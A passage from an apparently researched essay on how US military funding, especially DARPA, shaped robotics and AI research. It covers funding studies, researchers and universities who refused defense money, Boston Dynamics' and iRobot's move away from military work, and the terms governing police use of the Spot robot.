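The funding figures fit both arguments. If the budget was 25 times its prewar size and 2 percent came from civilian sources, the civilian money equaled about half the prewar budget. Defense agencies could therefore dominate physics without ending many of the projects physicists had pursued before the war. Forman was mainly concerned with what the field as a whole came to emphasize, while Kevles was mainly concerned with how much freedom physicists still had.

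Evidence about individual physicists is also mixed. Rohde (2026), in *What happens when universities partner with weapons labs*, reports that by the mid-1960s three quarters of new physics PhDs specialized in nuclear or solid-state physics, the fields that security agencies funded most generously. Some physicists dismissed cosmology and speculative quantum theory as not "real physics". But *Device Physics vis-à-vis Fundamental Physics in Cold War America* (2006) draws on the papers of physicists in quantum electronics and quantum optics, two fields often used to support Forman's argument, and finds that the same people who worked on military devices also pursued fundamental questions.

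Both findings can be true because a field can change direction even if none of its members do. Kaiser shows that after the war, the number of physics PhDs grew twice as fast as the number in all other fields combined. A student who started in 1955 and chose solid-state physics for its money and jobs was not abandoning another line of research. Funders can influence robotics in the same way, by deciding which laboratories can afford more students. Asking senior roboticists whether DARPA ever changed their minds would miss this effect.

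### An indulgent funder

Philip Agre earned a PhD at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) recalls that the early laboratories worked for more than 20 years with very little detailed direction from DARPA and other military funders.

Agre's own funding came first from the Hertz Foundation, which existed to promote military research. Its fellows had to attend some lunchtime speeches by Edward Teller, who helped design the hydrogen bomb. But the foundation knowingly supported several students who opposed militarism, and Agre spent many paid months reading philosophy and literary theory alongside his technical work. He concluded that if AI was the military's servant, it had "a wildly indulgent master", a line Thomas Haigh quotes in Communications of the ACM.

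Haigh adds that in the 1960s DARPA funded well-connected groups without holding formal competitions or requiring specific promises of results. Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the MIT laboratory, reportedly thought Defense Department money was less intellectually corrosive than money from the Commerce or Education departments would have been.

Agre did not think the funding was neutral, however. He argued that researchers and their sponsors both saw the world as one large technical system, in which people were components under central command. Broad topics such as planning, vision and learning suited both groups. A student could choose a problem within one of these topics and feel unconstrained, while an official could easily explain to superiors why the military needed machines that planned. Shakey's planner fits this description, since its builders could treat it as a general theory of problem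 solving and its funders could treat it as a step toward a robot scout.

This is a version of mutual influence, and it explains why nobody needed to give orders. It is hard to test, because researchers who agree with their funders behave the same way whether the funders persuaded them or chose them because they already agreed. Agre's account also covers an unusually lenient period at an elite laboratory. The LittleDog teams had a much stricter funder and risked losing their place at each phase.

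### What the military asked for

Evidence comes from the military's own funding calls as well as from researchers' memories. Widder and colleagues studied these calls, starting with 46,175 documents from grants.gov, the US government's public grants database. They kept the 9,292 from the Defense Department, then discarded non-PDF files, which were mostly budget forms and templates. That left 7,187 documents from late 2007 to late 2023.

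Nobody could read all of these closely, so the researchers used software to help choose which to read. They built a searchable database and grouped calls whose titles differed by only a few characters, which revealed programs that the department reissued every year or so. They also divided the text into 40 themes using a topic model, a statistical method that sorts passages by the words that tend to occur together. They then read selected documents, including those from three long-running basic research programs and a set of DARPA calls that mentioned AI.

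Calls for basic research often named battlefield uses. In the 2024 call for the Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship, officials invited ambitious "blue sky" research without specific applications, but required it to be "related to long-term national security needs". They suggested that work on neural activity could help connect soldiers to future AI systems. Another call was for basic research on an "Internet of Battlefield Things", with a route to applied funding for work that went further.

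Widder and colleagues also found a pattern that they call "one small problem". Officials praise a method, point out why it does not yet work in realistic conditions, and ask for research to fix the shortcoming, so both successes and failures become reasons for more funding. In 2011, for example, officials objected that game theory described "emotionless geniuses" rather than ordinary people. Ten years later they praised reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, for its success at games such as chess and Go, but doubted that it would work on practical problems.

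Almost every grant proposal, civilian or military, explains what earlier work failed to do. Military officials influence research by choosing which of those shortcomings to address. In 2010, DARPA asked for a "smart camera" that could ride on an unmanned ground vehicle and recognize actions as well as objects. One of its examples was a vehicle approaching a checkpoint. A civilian funder might have wanted a camera that noticed when an elderly person fell. Much of the underlying research would be the same, but the researchers would collect different videos and count different mistakes.

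The calls also show officials following researchers. Widder and colleagues found that fashionable academic methods soon appeared in the calls, although one example, generative adversarial networks (a technique for generating realistic data), was ten years old when a 2024 call focused on it. Officials were slow to accept deep learning, the use of large neural networks. In 2018 they complained of its "crippling fragility", and several calls prohibited it. Their tone changed around 2020, well after universities and technology companies had adopted deep learning, so military funders clearly did not lead AI researchers to it.

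Widder and colleagues conclude that the department and academic researchers enlist each other. Fuchs describes how this can happen, based on more than 50 interviews about DARPA's work on semiconductors. Before 2001, program managers brought leading scientists together to discuss new directions, then gave small grants to researchers pursuing similar ideas without knowing one another. The managers looked for themes that matched military needs, required the researchers to share results at workshops, and used DARPA's approval to attract other funders. The next solicitation might therefore include a scientist's own idea, now tied to a military purpose.

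The study's main limit is that Widder and colleagues read the department's calls for research, not the grants it awarded or the work researchers then did. The winner of a grant for "remote sensing over the battlefield" could spend three years measuring forests. Widder and colleagues acknowledge that studying the contracts would deepen their work. They also chose documents to interpret rather than to count, so they cannot say what share of basic research calls mention battlefields.

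The collection begins in late 2007, after DARPA had launched the programs behind BigDog, LittleDog and the self-driving races. So it is better evidence of how the department now describes AI than of how walking robots and self-driving cars began.

One of the three researchers, Sireesh Gururaja, thanks the military for partly supporting his work, though not this study. Like Agre's reading of philosophy, his case shows that researchers with military funding can have room to dissent, but not that the funding leaves a whole field's priorities unchanged.

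### Projects painted blue, then white

Researchers can make their work sound more military than it is. Cold War funders called this "painting projects blue". Rohde, a historian at the University of Michigan, describes an example from the university's Willow Run Laboratories, which did mostly classified military research. In the late 1950s the university set aside $250,000 from a large contract on combat surveillance for basic research by its teaching faculty. Psychologists began to present their studies of stress and group problem solving as relevant to surveillance, and philosophers adapted their theories of logic.

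Rohde uses this history to criticize a $1.25 billion computing facility that the university announced in 2024 with Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons. Los Alamos would get 85 percent of the planned space. In an August 2026 report, Rohde predicts that the partnership will push the university's computing research toward questions about nuclear weapons. Rohde describes such influence as mutual accommodation rather than coercion, and thinks cuts to civilian science agencies will strengthen it.

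The prediction is reasonable, but relabeling is weak evidence for it. If a psychologist adds a paragraph about radar operators to a proposal and then runs the experiment they had always planned, the relabeling has mainly affected the funder's spending, not the science. Rohde would need evidence that the experiments changed as well as the proposals. The figures on physics PhDs are more persuasive because they record what people studied. The Michigan project is also about nuclear computing, and the Energy Department, which runs Los Alamos, has a narrower mission than the many defense agencies that fund robots.

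Scientists can also hide military influence. The historian Naomi Oreskes found that oceanographers funded by the US Navy had "painted their projects white", according to *Science on a Mission*, Watkins and Ohnesorge's review of her 2021 book. The deep-sea submersible Alvin became famous for helping to discover hydrothermal vents. The Navy wanted it for purposes such as submarine salvage, though many accounts attribute its development to scientific curiosity. *Exploring the Depths of Scientific Patronage*, in Issues in Science and Technology, adds that Alvin spent its first three years on strategic missions and that oceanographers initially showed no interest in using it.

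Oceanographers were slow to learn about marine life. When Navy funding fell after the Cold War, some proposed to measure ocean warming by sending loud sounds through the water. Marine biologists and members of the public feared that the noise would harm whales and other mammals, and the oceanographers had little evidence to offer in response. For decades the Navy, their main funder, had needed to know how sound traveled through the sea and had much less reason to study its effect on animals.

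The gap in oceanography resembles the lack of attention to contact safety in military robotics. In both cases, the funder paid to make a machine or method work and had little incentive to study how it might harm bystanders. But the Navy's research office was the only patron of American oceanography for several decades, according to Issues in Science and Technology. Robotics had other funders, and German insurers eventually paid for the missing contact safety measurements. Military money probably influenced which safety questions American roboticists studied, but others in the field could still study the rest.

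### What economists have measured

Economists have better methods for isolating cause and effect, although none of their main studies is about robotics. *The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) examines whether defense research replaces private research or encourages more of it. It compares industries across wealthy countries and also compares companies within France. Because governments may give money to industries that are already growing, the study relies on changes in national defense budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on any one industry's prospects.

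Moretti and colleagues found that a 10 percent increase in government-funded research led companies to raise their own research spending by roughly 5 percent. An industry that had been spending $200 million of its own would add about $10 million. But in an earlier study, *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Goolsbee found that federal spending raised researchers' pay, so some of the extra money bought the same work at a higher price. He estimated that studies that ignored this could overstate the benefits by 30 to 50 percent. Moretti and colleagues checked whether the money had only raised pay and found that companies had also hired more researchers.

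These results are more about the amount of research than its direction. They make it less likely that defense money simply displaced civilian robotics, but a larger field can still lean toward military problems. Goolsbee's concern may also apply strongly to robotics, where experienced people are scarce and a new program can hire them away from other work.

*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to answering whether the money changed the direction of research. The Air Force had traditionally asked small companies for specific technologies. In 2018 it also began holding open competitions, in which companies could propose anything they thought the service might need. The researchers compared companies that scored just above the cutoff for an award with those just below it. The two groups were probably similar, so later differences between them were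 likely due to the award.

Winning an open competition raised a company's chance of attracting venture capital by about 5 percentage points and made later military contracts more likely. Winning a conventional competition had no measurable effect on either, but it made the company more likely to win another award from the same program. The detailed requests in conventional competitions may therefore keep some companies working on small military projects that don't lead to other work.

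Raibert's first grant was closer to an open competition, and LittleDog was closer to a conventional one. But the Air Force awards were small and went to companies, while DARPA's robotics programs lasted for years and often paid universities. The study also followed companies for only a short time, whereas BigDog took more than a decade to lead to a robot that ordinary businesses could buy.

Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, studied targeted funding calls from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. He used the text of scientists' earlier publications to measure how close each call was to their existing work, and found that getting scientists to move even slightly away from their usual topics took a substantial amount of extra money.

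If roboticists are like medical researchers, a DARPA program manager will mostly attract people who already work on something close to the problem. But medical researchers can usually apply for grants on topics they choose. Roboticists who need an expensive machine have fewer alternatives, so DARPA may be able to get them to change topics for less money, especially when it supplies the robot, as it did with LittleDog.

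### Legged robots

Raibert had chosen to work on legged robots before DARPA gave him his first grant, which fits the view that funders paid for what researchers already wanted to do. This account comes mostly from Raibert himself, and the case of Oreskes's oceanographers is a reason to treat it with care. But the machines support it, since a team trying to please the military would not have spent years on robots that could not leave the laboratory.

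The influence became mutual in the 2000s. DARPA took up an idea Raibert had helped establish, that robots could be modeled on animals, and added its own requirements, such as that LS3 carry a heavy load over a long distance.

Boston Dynamics kept Raibert's ideas in its civilian robot, Spot, but dropped DARPA's requirements, as we would expect if the researchers and their funder had influenced each other. The hydraulics might have disappeared anyway because motors and batteries were improving, but those improvements don't explain why the company stopped trying to build robots that could carry 400 pounds.

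DARPA was less successful when it tried to change the field's methods. Its Learning Locomotion program got six teams to use machine learning for a few years, but BigDog kept its hand-designed rules, and learned controllers became common in the field only much later.

### Self-driving vehicles

The case for redirection is stronger for self-driving vehicles. Few vision researchers wanted the Autonomous Land Vehicle once they were free to choose. Carnegie Mellon's researchers were already interested in following roads, but DARPA made the problem much larger and more urgent than they would have made it themselves.

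The desert races led more researchers to change direction. Sebastian Thrun, who later started Google's self-driving car program, had worked on museum tour-guide robots before the races. The public money also attracted private money on a small scale, as sponsors covered much of the teams' costs.

European governments and carmakers started a large self-driving car program, Prometheus, in 1987, so the idea did not depend on DARPA. DARPA's races most likely affected when American companies took up the technology and who they hired to develop it.

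Thrun and his colleagues kept working on self-driving after the races ended because Google and other companies were willing to pay for the same skills. If military funding had simply redirected their research, they would have returned to their old subjects. But the companies cared about roads, so DARPA had to start RACER for off-road driving. The military had moved people into self-driving research, but it could not keep them working on military terrain once civilian employers offered to pay.

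## Why have some researchers and universities refused military money?

Benjamin Kuipers, who later co-wrote a history of Shakey, finished his PhD in the late 1970s and wanted to keep studying cognitive maps, the mental models people use to find their way around. According to The Village Voice's *Make Robots Not War*, he found only one agency interested in paying for this, and it wanted to build smart cruise missiles. Kuipers switched to artificial intelligence for medicine and vowed never to take military money.

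### Refusal as testimony

Kuipers, a pacifist, also turns down military money for research he approves of. He accepts that military agencies fund some "virtuous research", but "a testimony has to be clear and visible to be useful," he said in a statement quoted by the student newspaper Trinity News. If he took a grant for a rescue robot and refused one for a missile, people would need to know about both decisions to see that he objected to anything.

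Kuipers also worries that repeated grant renewals can draw a professor into military work. After a decade or two, he told The Village Voice, "you have become a different person". In his example, a professor starts with a harmless project and soon has students who depend on the money. At the first renewal, the program officer asks for the same research with a military example in the proposal. At the next, money for pure research is short, but some is available for military applications. Later the professor is visiting commanders to persuade them that the work will help in the field.

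Kuipers's account suggests that relabeling a project can eventually change the research itself. His evidence is what he saw happen to colleagues he doesn't name. Someone could test the idea by comparing one laboratory's successive proposals with its published papers.

Refusing military money also forced Kuipers to change research subjects. A study that followed only researchers who accepted military grants would miss this effect.

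Steve Potter, a neuroscientist in Atlanta, built a robot controlled by living rat neurons and refused to take "a penny" from the military for it, in The Village Voice's words. His father had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory on a radar for mapping Venus, and the same technology later steered cruise missiles. Potter relied on civilian funders such as the National Institutes of Health. The Defense Department could still read his published papers, but he mainly wanted to deny the military any credit for his work.

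Potter kept a note on his bulletin board, adapted from the philosopher John Passmore. It says that a scientist who takes Navy money is cheating if he knows the work will be useless to the Navy, and must take responsibility for the outcome if he knows it will be useful. Peter Zimmerman, a physicist who opposed the "Star Wars" missile defense program of the 1980s, was not troubled by the idea of taking money for work that would be useless to the funder. He advised friends to take the program's money and "do some useful physics with it".

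Kuipers and Potter were among the few scientists who refused military money. The physicist Steven Weinberg told The Village Voice in 2003 that many people had refused it during the Vietnam War, but that he knew of nobody who still did. Illah Nourbakhsh, the Carnegie Mellon roboticist who warned that DARPA's disaster robots could handle rifles, also refused military money.

### Five reasons to examine a funder

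Bretl, Righetti and Madhavan (2019) put the question to roboticists in general, in a magazine that many of them receive from their professional society. They compared the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein's donations to MIT with Google's work on software to analyze military drone video. In both cases, institutions had concealed the source of the money, and some people argued that only the quality of the work mattered. The three roboticists gave five reasons to think about the source as well:

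- Public anger at a funder can spread to researchers whose own work is harmless.
- Researchers may end up hiding the source of the money or contributing to illegal acts.
- Researchers who say they work for the public good can lose credibility, and senior ones set an example for their students.
- Funders give grants partly to change what researchers work on.
- A funder can advertise the research it pays for and benefit from scientists' good reputation.

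The risks to reputation depend on who is judging. Many Americans admire the military, so a DARPA grant is much less likely to cause a scandal than a donation from Epstein. The last reason may apply even more strongly to a popular agency. DARPA's Robotics Challenge, for example, associated the agency with disaster relief, and every university that entered helped make that association credible.

Bretl and colleagues wanted to start a discussion, not to tell roboticists to refuse military grants. Their reasons are most useful for deciding whether to accept a particular grant. For instance, a professor could ask whether the funder will want to approve publications or use the robot in its advertising.

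### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

Some researchers have tried to influence military programs collectively. In 1981 a group at Xerox's research center in Palo Alto, California, started a mailing list about the danger of nuclear war. The center had a reputation as a place to work on computers without pressure to apply for DARPA money, according to *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020). The group became Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Its founders included Severo Ornstein, who had worked on a military air defense system, and Lucy Suchman, who four decades later co-wrote the study of defense funding calls.

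The members debated whether to argue that computerized warfare was wrong or that it would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, favored the technical argument, which drew on their expertise. They pointed out that nobody could test the Star Wars software under realistic conditions before a nuclear attack, and that such a large program would certainly contain errors.

In 1984 Ornstein, Smith and Suchman made a similar case against DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which paid for the Autonomous Land Vehicle. They warned that artificial intelligence systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations" and opposed using them to make decisions when a mistake could be devastating. The vehicle's obstacle-avoidance software soon had the kind of trouble they had warned about.

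The technical argument that the weapons were unreliable persuaded people who were not pacifists, but it would no longer hold if engineers solved that problem. DARPA later paid for research on the problem in its Assured Autonomy program, though there is no sign that CPSR prompted it.

By 1989 the group had 21 chapters and 3,100 paying members. It did not stop Strategic Computing, which many computer scientists supported, including some at the Xerox center. Finn and DuPont say the group had a clearer success in civilian policy, where its analysis led the FBI to drop a planned expansion of a national crime database.

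The end of the Cold War made the group's original cause seem less urgent. Membership fell to 1,800 by 1995, and a $275,000 donation from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an internet rights group, shifted the group's work toward online civil liberties. When the group eventually dissolved, a former member noted in the Public Sphere Project's announcement, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, that cheap drones had made the original concern relevant again.

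### The KAIST boycott

In February 2018 KAIST, the South Korean university that had won DARPA's Robotics Challenge, opened a center for military artificial intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. A newspaper reported that the center would join a global competition to develop autonomous weapons. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist, organized a boycott by more than 50 researchers from 30 countries, including Kuipers and Suchman. *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute* (Conn, 2018) reprints their letter. They wrote that they would not visit KAIST, host its researchers or join its projects until its president promised that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control".

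KAIST's president, Sung-Chul Shin, replied that the university did not intend to build "killer robots" and would not research such weapons. Walsh initially said the answer left "some questions unanswered" (Crowder, 2018). By April 9, five days after the letter's publication, the researchers had accepted Shin's assurances and ended the boycott.

The boycott quickly won a public promise, probably because the researchers asked for something specific that KAIST could grant without giving up much. The center stayed open and kept its partner, even though the researchers had also objected that Hanwha made cluster munitions and an armed sentry robot, according to Times Higher Education's *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off*. The published assurances did not provide for outside inspections or define meaningful human control, so KAIST could work on many kinds of weapons without breaking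 its promise.

Signing the boycott also carried little risk. Most signers stood to lose a visit or a joint project in another country, whereas Kuipers had given up the only funding he could find for his subject.

### Where universities draw the line

Universities restrict secret research more often than military research in general. Secrecy conflicts with their ordinary work because other scientists can't check results they aren't allowed to see. According to *University robotics*, a student's opinion article (Schloerb, 1982), the University of Michigan's governing board in 1972 restricted classified research with any specific purpose "to destroy human life".

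The restriction mostly moved the research elsewhere. A new institute in the same city, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan, took over most of the banned projects. By 1982 the institute's president sat on a steering committee at the university's robotics center, which was asking the Air Force for $7.3 million over three years. That grant would have supplied 70 percent of the center's budget. The restriction did not prevent the request because the robotics research was not secret.

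Restrictions on military work can keep a university out of it, but they do little to keep out the university's people and ideas. After student protests against the Vietnam War, Stanford University separated from the Stanford Research Institute, where DARPA was paying for Shakey, and the institute carried on as an independent organization. The University of Tokyo's restriction did not keep SCHAFT's founders out of DARPA's competition.

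Some German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for peaceful or civilian purposes. These clauses can cover open research as well as secret work, but they are hard to apply to robotics because so much of the research has both civilian and military uses.

Carnegie Mellon University has embraced military work. In 2019 the Army launched an artificial intelligence task force at the university's National Robotics Engineering Center, with a planned investment of $72 million. Some students and faculty told the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2019) that they were disillusioned, although they knew about the university's long history with the Defense Department. The university's *Building Mission-ready Technology and Talent* (2026) promotes its robotics as a way to meet national security needs.

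Individuals there can still decide for themselves which work to refuse. Nourbakhsh ran a laboratory without military money. Emily Hamner, a research assistant of his, told The Village Voice that she would judge a military project by its likely benefits and harms. She did not think she would train "a shooting robot to recognize human targets".

### The case for taking the money

Many researchers who take military money believe that their country needs an army with good technology. In *Should Scientists and Engineers Resist Taking Military Money?*, Horgan reports that the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno argues that the United States has a right to defend itself and that some new weapons may be more humane than bombs. Much military research is purely protective. An official from the Office of Naval Research cited artificial blood and sensors that could detect a chemical attack on the New York subway.

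This is a good reply to anyone who isn't a pacifist. Kuipers's complete refusal sends a clear message, but it rules out work on a blood substitute as well as work on a cruise missile. Joanna Bryson, an artificial intelligence researcher, chose between projects instead. Bryson (2016) writes in *Why I took military funding* that in the early 2000s the United States was funding only battlefield robotics in her area, and that she moved to England partly to avoid it. In 2008 the Air Force invited her to study how behavior varies between cultures. She accepted because she believed that American planners' ignorance of such differences had led to many Afghan and Iraqi deaths.

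Others argue that refusing leaves the work to people with fewer scruples. In *My life as a NATO collaborator*, Borenstein (1989), a pacifist computer scientist, describes how he came to advise the alliance. He told an officer that some of the officer's ideas were extremely dangerous, and the officer replied that this was a reason for him to come.

But advisers can't make the military listen. John Horgan, a science journalist, once sold a defense contractor his ideas for fighting terrorism. The contractor rejected only the idea he thought would really work, which was to distribute Gene Sharp's writings on nonviolent resistance, as "too political". The military had been more open-minded in 1968, when DARPA gave Sharp a grant for that research.

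Another defense is that much of the research is basic and has little to do with weapons. Emelia Probasco, a veteran who studies military technology at Georgetown University, told PublicSource that defense funding for universities is often "far removed" from weapons and frequently supports health care or office work. Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia (2026), in *The implicated scientist*, reply that even basic research builds relationships between universities and the military, and that ideas and trained people later move through these relationships. They cite Widder and colleagues' finding that officials want basic research to serve military goals.

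It is also hard to tell which subjects are harmless. When Bryson was deciding about the Air Force grant, an acquaintance who studied the evolution of language objected angrily that her field "can't be used for anything good or bad", but Bryson's proposal was based on research in that field. Peter Singer, the Brookings analyst, met a researcher who had a Navy contract for a baseball-playing robot and thought his work had nothing to do with war. Singer asked him how different catching a fly ball was from intercepting a missile.

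The most practical objection to refusing military money is that many researchers have no other source of funding. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists told The Village Voice that the Defense Department was the only funder for some kinds of technology. An opinion article in The Cornell Daily Sun (2026) warned that if Cornell cut ties with defense companies, research projects could stop and tuition could rise.

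Volokhova and Hernandez-Garcia recommend civilian grants and foundations where possible, but recognize that a tenured professor can refuse military money more safely than a junior researcher or a foreign student can. Refusing will become harder if Congress makes the deep cuts to the National Science Foundation that the administration has requested.

### What machine-learning researchers said in 2019

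Public refusals are rare, but many researchers share some of the objections. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed 524 people in September and October 2019 who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They asked whether respondents supported or opposed other researchers in their country working on three military uses of artificial intelligence. The average ratings below are on a scale from −2 (strongly oppose) to 2 (strongly support).

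| Military use | Strongly opposed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal autonomous weapons | 58% | −1.3 |
| Surveillance for intelligence agencies | 20% | −0.3 |
| Logistics | 6% | 0.5 |

The respondents therefore objected much more to particular uses than to military work in general, a position closer to Bryson's than to Kuipers's. They would probably have had little objection to most of the robots DARPA paid for, such as LS3, which was built for logistics.

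Thirty-one percent of the respondents said they would resign or threaten to if their organization decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Saying so in a survey is easier than doing it. Only 17 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Opinions may also have changed since 2019, especially after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even in 2019, roboticists might have answered differently, because they depend more on expensive hardware and have fewer funders to choose from.

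Zhang and colleagues also asked people to rate, from 0 to 3, how much they trusted various institutions to develop artificial intelligence in the public interest. Respondents working in the United States gave the US military an average of 0.73, while the American public had given it 1.56 in a similar survey. The Defense Department helped pay for the research through its Minerva program for social science. Michael Horowitz, one of the researchers, later led the revision of Directive 3000.09.

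## How did robot companies move away from defense work?

In 2016 iRobot, the Massachusetts maker of the PackBot, left military work by selling its defense business to investors. The staff went with the business, so the engineers could continue that work. Boston Dynamics instead kept its engineers and moved away from military customers over several years, under three successive owners.

### iRobot sells its defense business

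DARPA helped pay for the early development of iRobot's PackBot, and the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq created a large market for it. By early 2016 iRobot had delivered more than 6,000 defense robots of four types, according to Robohub's *iRobot sells off defense & security division* (2016).

iRobot also made home robots, including the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In spring 2014 it began to review the future of its defense business, which had revenue of $45.5 million that year, as Wilkers (2016) reports. In February 2016 it agreed to sell the business to Arlington Capital Partners, a private equity firm in Washington, for up to $45 million. Part of that sum depended on later milestones, so Arlington paid at most about one year's revenue. Neither side can have expected rapid growth. Most American troops had left Iraq by then, and far fewer remained in Afghanistan, which probably reduced demand for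 bomb-disposal robots.

Colin Angle, iRobot's chief executive, said the sale would "maximize shareholder value" by letting the company concentrate on its "much larger Home segment", according to Microwave Journal. His explanation included no moral objection to military work. When the deal closed that April, iRobot (2016) announced that it would put the proceeds toward an $85 million share buyback.

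The sale did not reduce the supply of military robots either. Arlington turned the business into a new company, Endeavor Robotics, and iRobot's defense managers and staff moved to it, so the armed services could keep buying the same robots from the same people. Arlington Capital Partners (2016) called Endeavor the largest independent supplier of ground robots to the Defense Department.

### Boston Dynamics changes owners

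Boston Dynamics depended much more on the military. As a private company, it did not have to publish its revenue, but it had no outside investors for about 20 years, and DARPA had paid for its best-known robots. Fortune (2022) mentions a 2012 DARPA contract worth nearly $10 million.

Google bought Boston Dynamics in 2013. According to Engadget's *What you need to know about DARPA, the Pentagon's mad science division*, Google promised to fulfill the existing military contracts but made clear that it would not pursue government funding. Military work therefore ended gradually. The Marines continued to test LS3, the robot pack mule, and an early Spot while Google owned the company. Darrow (2015) reported in *Why the Marines Don’t Want Google’s Robot Soldiers in Combat* that funding for LS3 had almost run out by the end of 2015.

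Google's parent company, Alphabet, agreed in 2017 to sell Boston Dynamics to SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor that pushed the robot maker to sell its robots commercially. In 2021 the South Korean carmaker Hyundai bought 80 percent of Boston Dynamics in a deal that valued it at about $1.1 billion. In July 2026 Hyundai announced that it would buy SoftBank's remaining shares.

Civilian customers have not made Boston Dynamics profitable. It lost about 8.5 billion yuan (roughly $1.2 billion) from 2021 to 2025, nearly a third of it in 2025, according to *波士顿动力任命AI老将罗希特·普拉萨德为新任CEO，加速Physical AI商业化* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Hyundai is therefore covering the kind of costs that DARPA contracts once covered.

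Robert Playter stepped down in February 2026 after six years as chief executive of Boston Dynamics. Rohit Prasad, formerly the head scientist for Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, took over on October 7, according to Reuters' *Boston Dynamics appoints ex-Amazon executive Rohit Prasad as CEO* (2026). Prasad had earlier spent nearly 14 years at Raytheon BBN, the research arm of a defense contractor, working on machine learning for government and commercial customers, according to The Pioneer's *Indian-origin AI executive Rohit Prasad named Boston Dynamics CEO* (2026).

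Prasad's new job is mainly about factories. *Amid Its Big Humanoid Robot Rollout* (Pearl, 2026) reports that the company plans to build 30,000 humanoid robots by 2028 and use 25,000 of them in Hyundai and Kia plants. At a center that opened in Georgia in September, its humanoid, Atlas, is learning to set out car parts in the order of assembly. In May the news site Semafor reported that the company was making four Atlas robots a month. At that rate, making 25,000 would take more than 500 years.

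### What a Spot buyer agrees to

In 2019 Boston Dynamics leased its four-legged robot, Spot, but did not sell it. Michael Perry, a vice president, said in WBUR's *Mass. State Police Tested Out Boston Dynamics’ Spot The Robot Dog* (2019) that leasing let the company choose its customers and take a robot back from anyone who broke the agreement. In June 2020 the company began selling Spot online, which let it reach more customers but gave it less control over them.

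Buyers still have to accept conditions. The December 2025 version of Boston Dynamics' *Spot Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020) forbids them to use Spot as a weapon, to support a weapon, or to intentionally hurt or intimidate people or animals. It also forbids illegal and "ultra-hazardous" uses. But Boston Dynamics has fewer ways to enforce these rules than it has under its *Spot Terms and Conditions of Lease* (2023).

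| | Leased Spot | Purchased Spot |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Boston Dynamics | Customer |
| Inspection by the company | With ten days' written notice | No right to inspect |
| Remedies for use as a weapon | Cancel the lease, repossess the robot, claim damages | End the software license, disable some or all functions, void the warranty |

Boston Dynamics asks customers about their plans before a sale but has no dependable way to discover a breach afterward. Spot records data as it works, and buyers agree that the company may use the data to answer support requests and improve its products. The listed purposes don't include catching violations, although a technician repairing a damaged robot might notice something suspicious. The company mostly has to rely on customers, journalists and the public to report violations.

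Disabling a robot is a serious penalty, since Spot can't walk without its software. The terms do not explain how the company would disable a robot whose owner keeps it offline. The penalty would also come after the harm. If Dallas police had used a Spot in 2016, when they killed a sniper with explosives carried by a bomb-disposal robot, Boston Dynamics could have disabled it only afterward.

Buyers also agree to follow Boston Dynamics' ethical principles, in which the company refuses to authorize the use of its robots as "autonomous targeting systems". However, the list of violations that allow the company to disable a robot does not include targeting. To disable one for this use, the company would have to argue that the targeting was also illegal or intended to harm someone.

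In its sales terms, Boston Dynamics deals with ordinary safety largely by keeping people away from its robots, much as DARPA did on its closed courses. The company warns that Spot is not intended for use near children or others who may not understand its hazards. Buyers must also acknowledge that a dynamically balancing robot may sometimes fall, and that a fall caused by its surroundings is not a defect.

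### Police in Massachusetts and New York

The Massachusetts State Police were the first American police force to use Spot. They borrowed one for three months in 2019 and used it as a mobile camera at two incidents. The ACLU of Massachusetts, a civil liberties group, requested records of the program but received no policy on how officers could use robots. One of its directors, Kade Crockford, told WBUR that the public needed a law and that "a terms of service agreement is just insufficient".

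Boston Dynamics now requires American police customers to publish a policy before their first Spot arrives, and to enroll in a training course. The policy should address privacy, surveillance, civil rights and weaponization. This partly answers the ACLU's complaint, but the police write the policy themselves, and the company sets no minimum for what the policy must forbid.

*A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025) reports that the Massachusetts police later bought two Spots for about $250,000 each, including accessories. In March 2024 they sent one, named Roscoe, into a house in Barnstable after someone inside fired at officers. Roscoe searched two floors and found an armed man in the basement, who knocked it over twice and then shot it three times (Fortune, 2024). The police eventually used tear gas and arrested him.

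Roscoe's operator, John Ragosa, recalled that the man was "stunned" by the robot. Boston Dynamics forbids using its robots to intimidate or harm people, and cornering a suspect with an unfamiliar machine is arguably intimidating. But in 2019 Perry suggested using Spot in hostage situations, so the company evidently interprets its rule more narrowly. That interpretation is reasonable in this case, because the man shot a robot when he might have shot an officer, but it leaves police a lot of freedom in less dangerous cases.

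Boston Dynamics' sales terms made no difference to the outcome in New York, because they banned weapons and the police used an unarmed camera robot. The police acquired a Spot in December 2020 and sent it to an apparent hostage situation in the Bronx, according to a report from the University of Michigan (2024). City council members and civil liberties groups objected, with critics focusing on the cost and the potential for surveillance. After the protest, the police ended the contract, worth about $94,000, on April 22, 2021, as WGBH (2021) reported. The city revived the program in April 2023, and the police later bought two Spots.

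### A paintball gun and a French exercise

In February 2021 MSCHF, an art collective in New York, mounted a paintball gun on a Spot robot and let internet users drive it around a gallery to shoot at artworks. Boston Dynamics condemned the project as a "provocative use" of its technology, according to Inquirer's *Art installation showcases robo-dog paintball rampage; Boston Dynamics condemns use of tech* (2021). The Conversation reports that the event ended with Spot malfunctioning. There is no good evidence that Boston Dynamics caused the malfunction.

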